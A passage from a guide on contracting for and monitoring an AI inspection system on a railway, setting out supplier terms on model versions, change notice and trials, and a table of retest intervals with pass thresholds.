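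The operator could submit the same 200 reports every day and look for changed answers. This might reveal a complete replacement, but a limited trial is much harder to notice. If the supplier sends 5% of requests to a new version, only about ten of the 200 reports reach it. If that version answers a fifth of them differently, two answers change, and the operator might take this for the model's normal variation. The contract therefore needs terms such as these:

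1. The supplier shall record with every answer the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, its filters and any connected tools.
2. The supplier shall give 90 days' notice before changing any of these, and give the assessor access to the new version throughout that period.
3. The supplier shall keep the accepted version in service until the new one passes its tests.
4. The supplier shall not send the operator's reports to any other version, even for a trial, without written consent.
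5. For an urgent security repair, the supplier may give 24 hours' notice. Inspectors shall then read all reports themselves until the assessor has tested the repaired version.

A supplier that rents its model from another company can promise only what that company has promised it. The operator should ask to see the supplier's terms with that company before signing, and continue the daily check in case the recorded version is wrong.

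### A retest schedule for the railway

The intervals below are examples, and a busy line might need shorter ones. The retest reserve covers roughly one repeat of the main tests, so the supplier should pay to retest any update beyond the one allowed each year.

| When | What to do | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Check the hash of the model file, the monitoring statistics and the flagged photographs | Stop using the camera if the hash is wrong, and investigate other alarms |
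| Every month | Compare the camera's answers with 300 defects found on foot | If it found fewer than 276, inspect the lines on foot until the assessor finds the cause |
| Every autumn | Photograph 300 known defects on foggy mornings | If it finds fewer than 258, stop relying on it in fog |
| Every year | Have the assessor spend five days trying new attacks | If fewer than 2,437 defects survive all attacks so far, send inspectors to every new repair |
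| Before any update or change of equipment | Repeat the tests listed for that event | Keep the accepted version in service |
| Within five working days of an incident | Save the photographs, model file and logs, and search for similar cases | Restrict the camera's use until the supplier has repaired the fault and the assessor has tested the repair |
| Every three years | Review the operating domain and threat model, and repeat all tests on new photographs | Treat it as a failed acceptance test |
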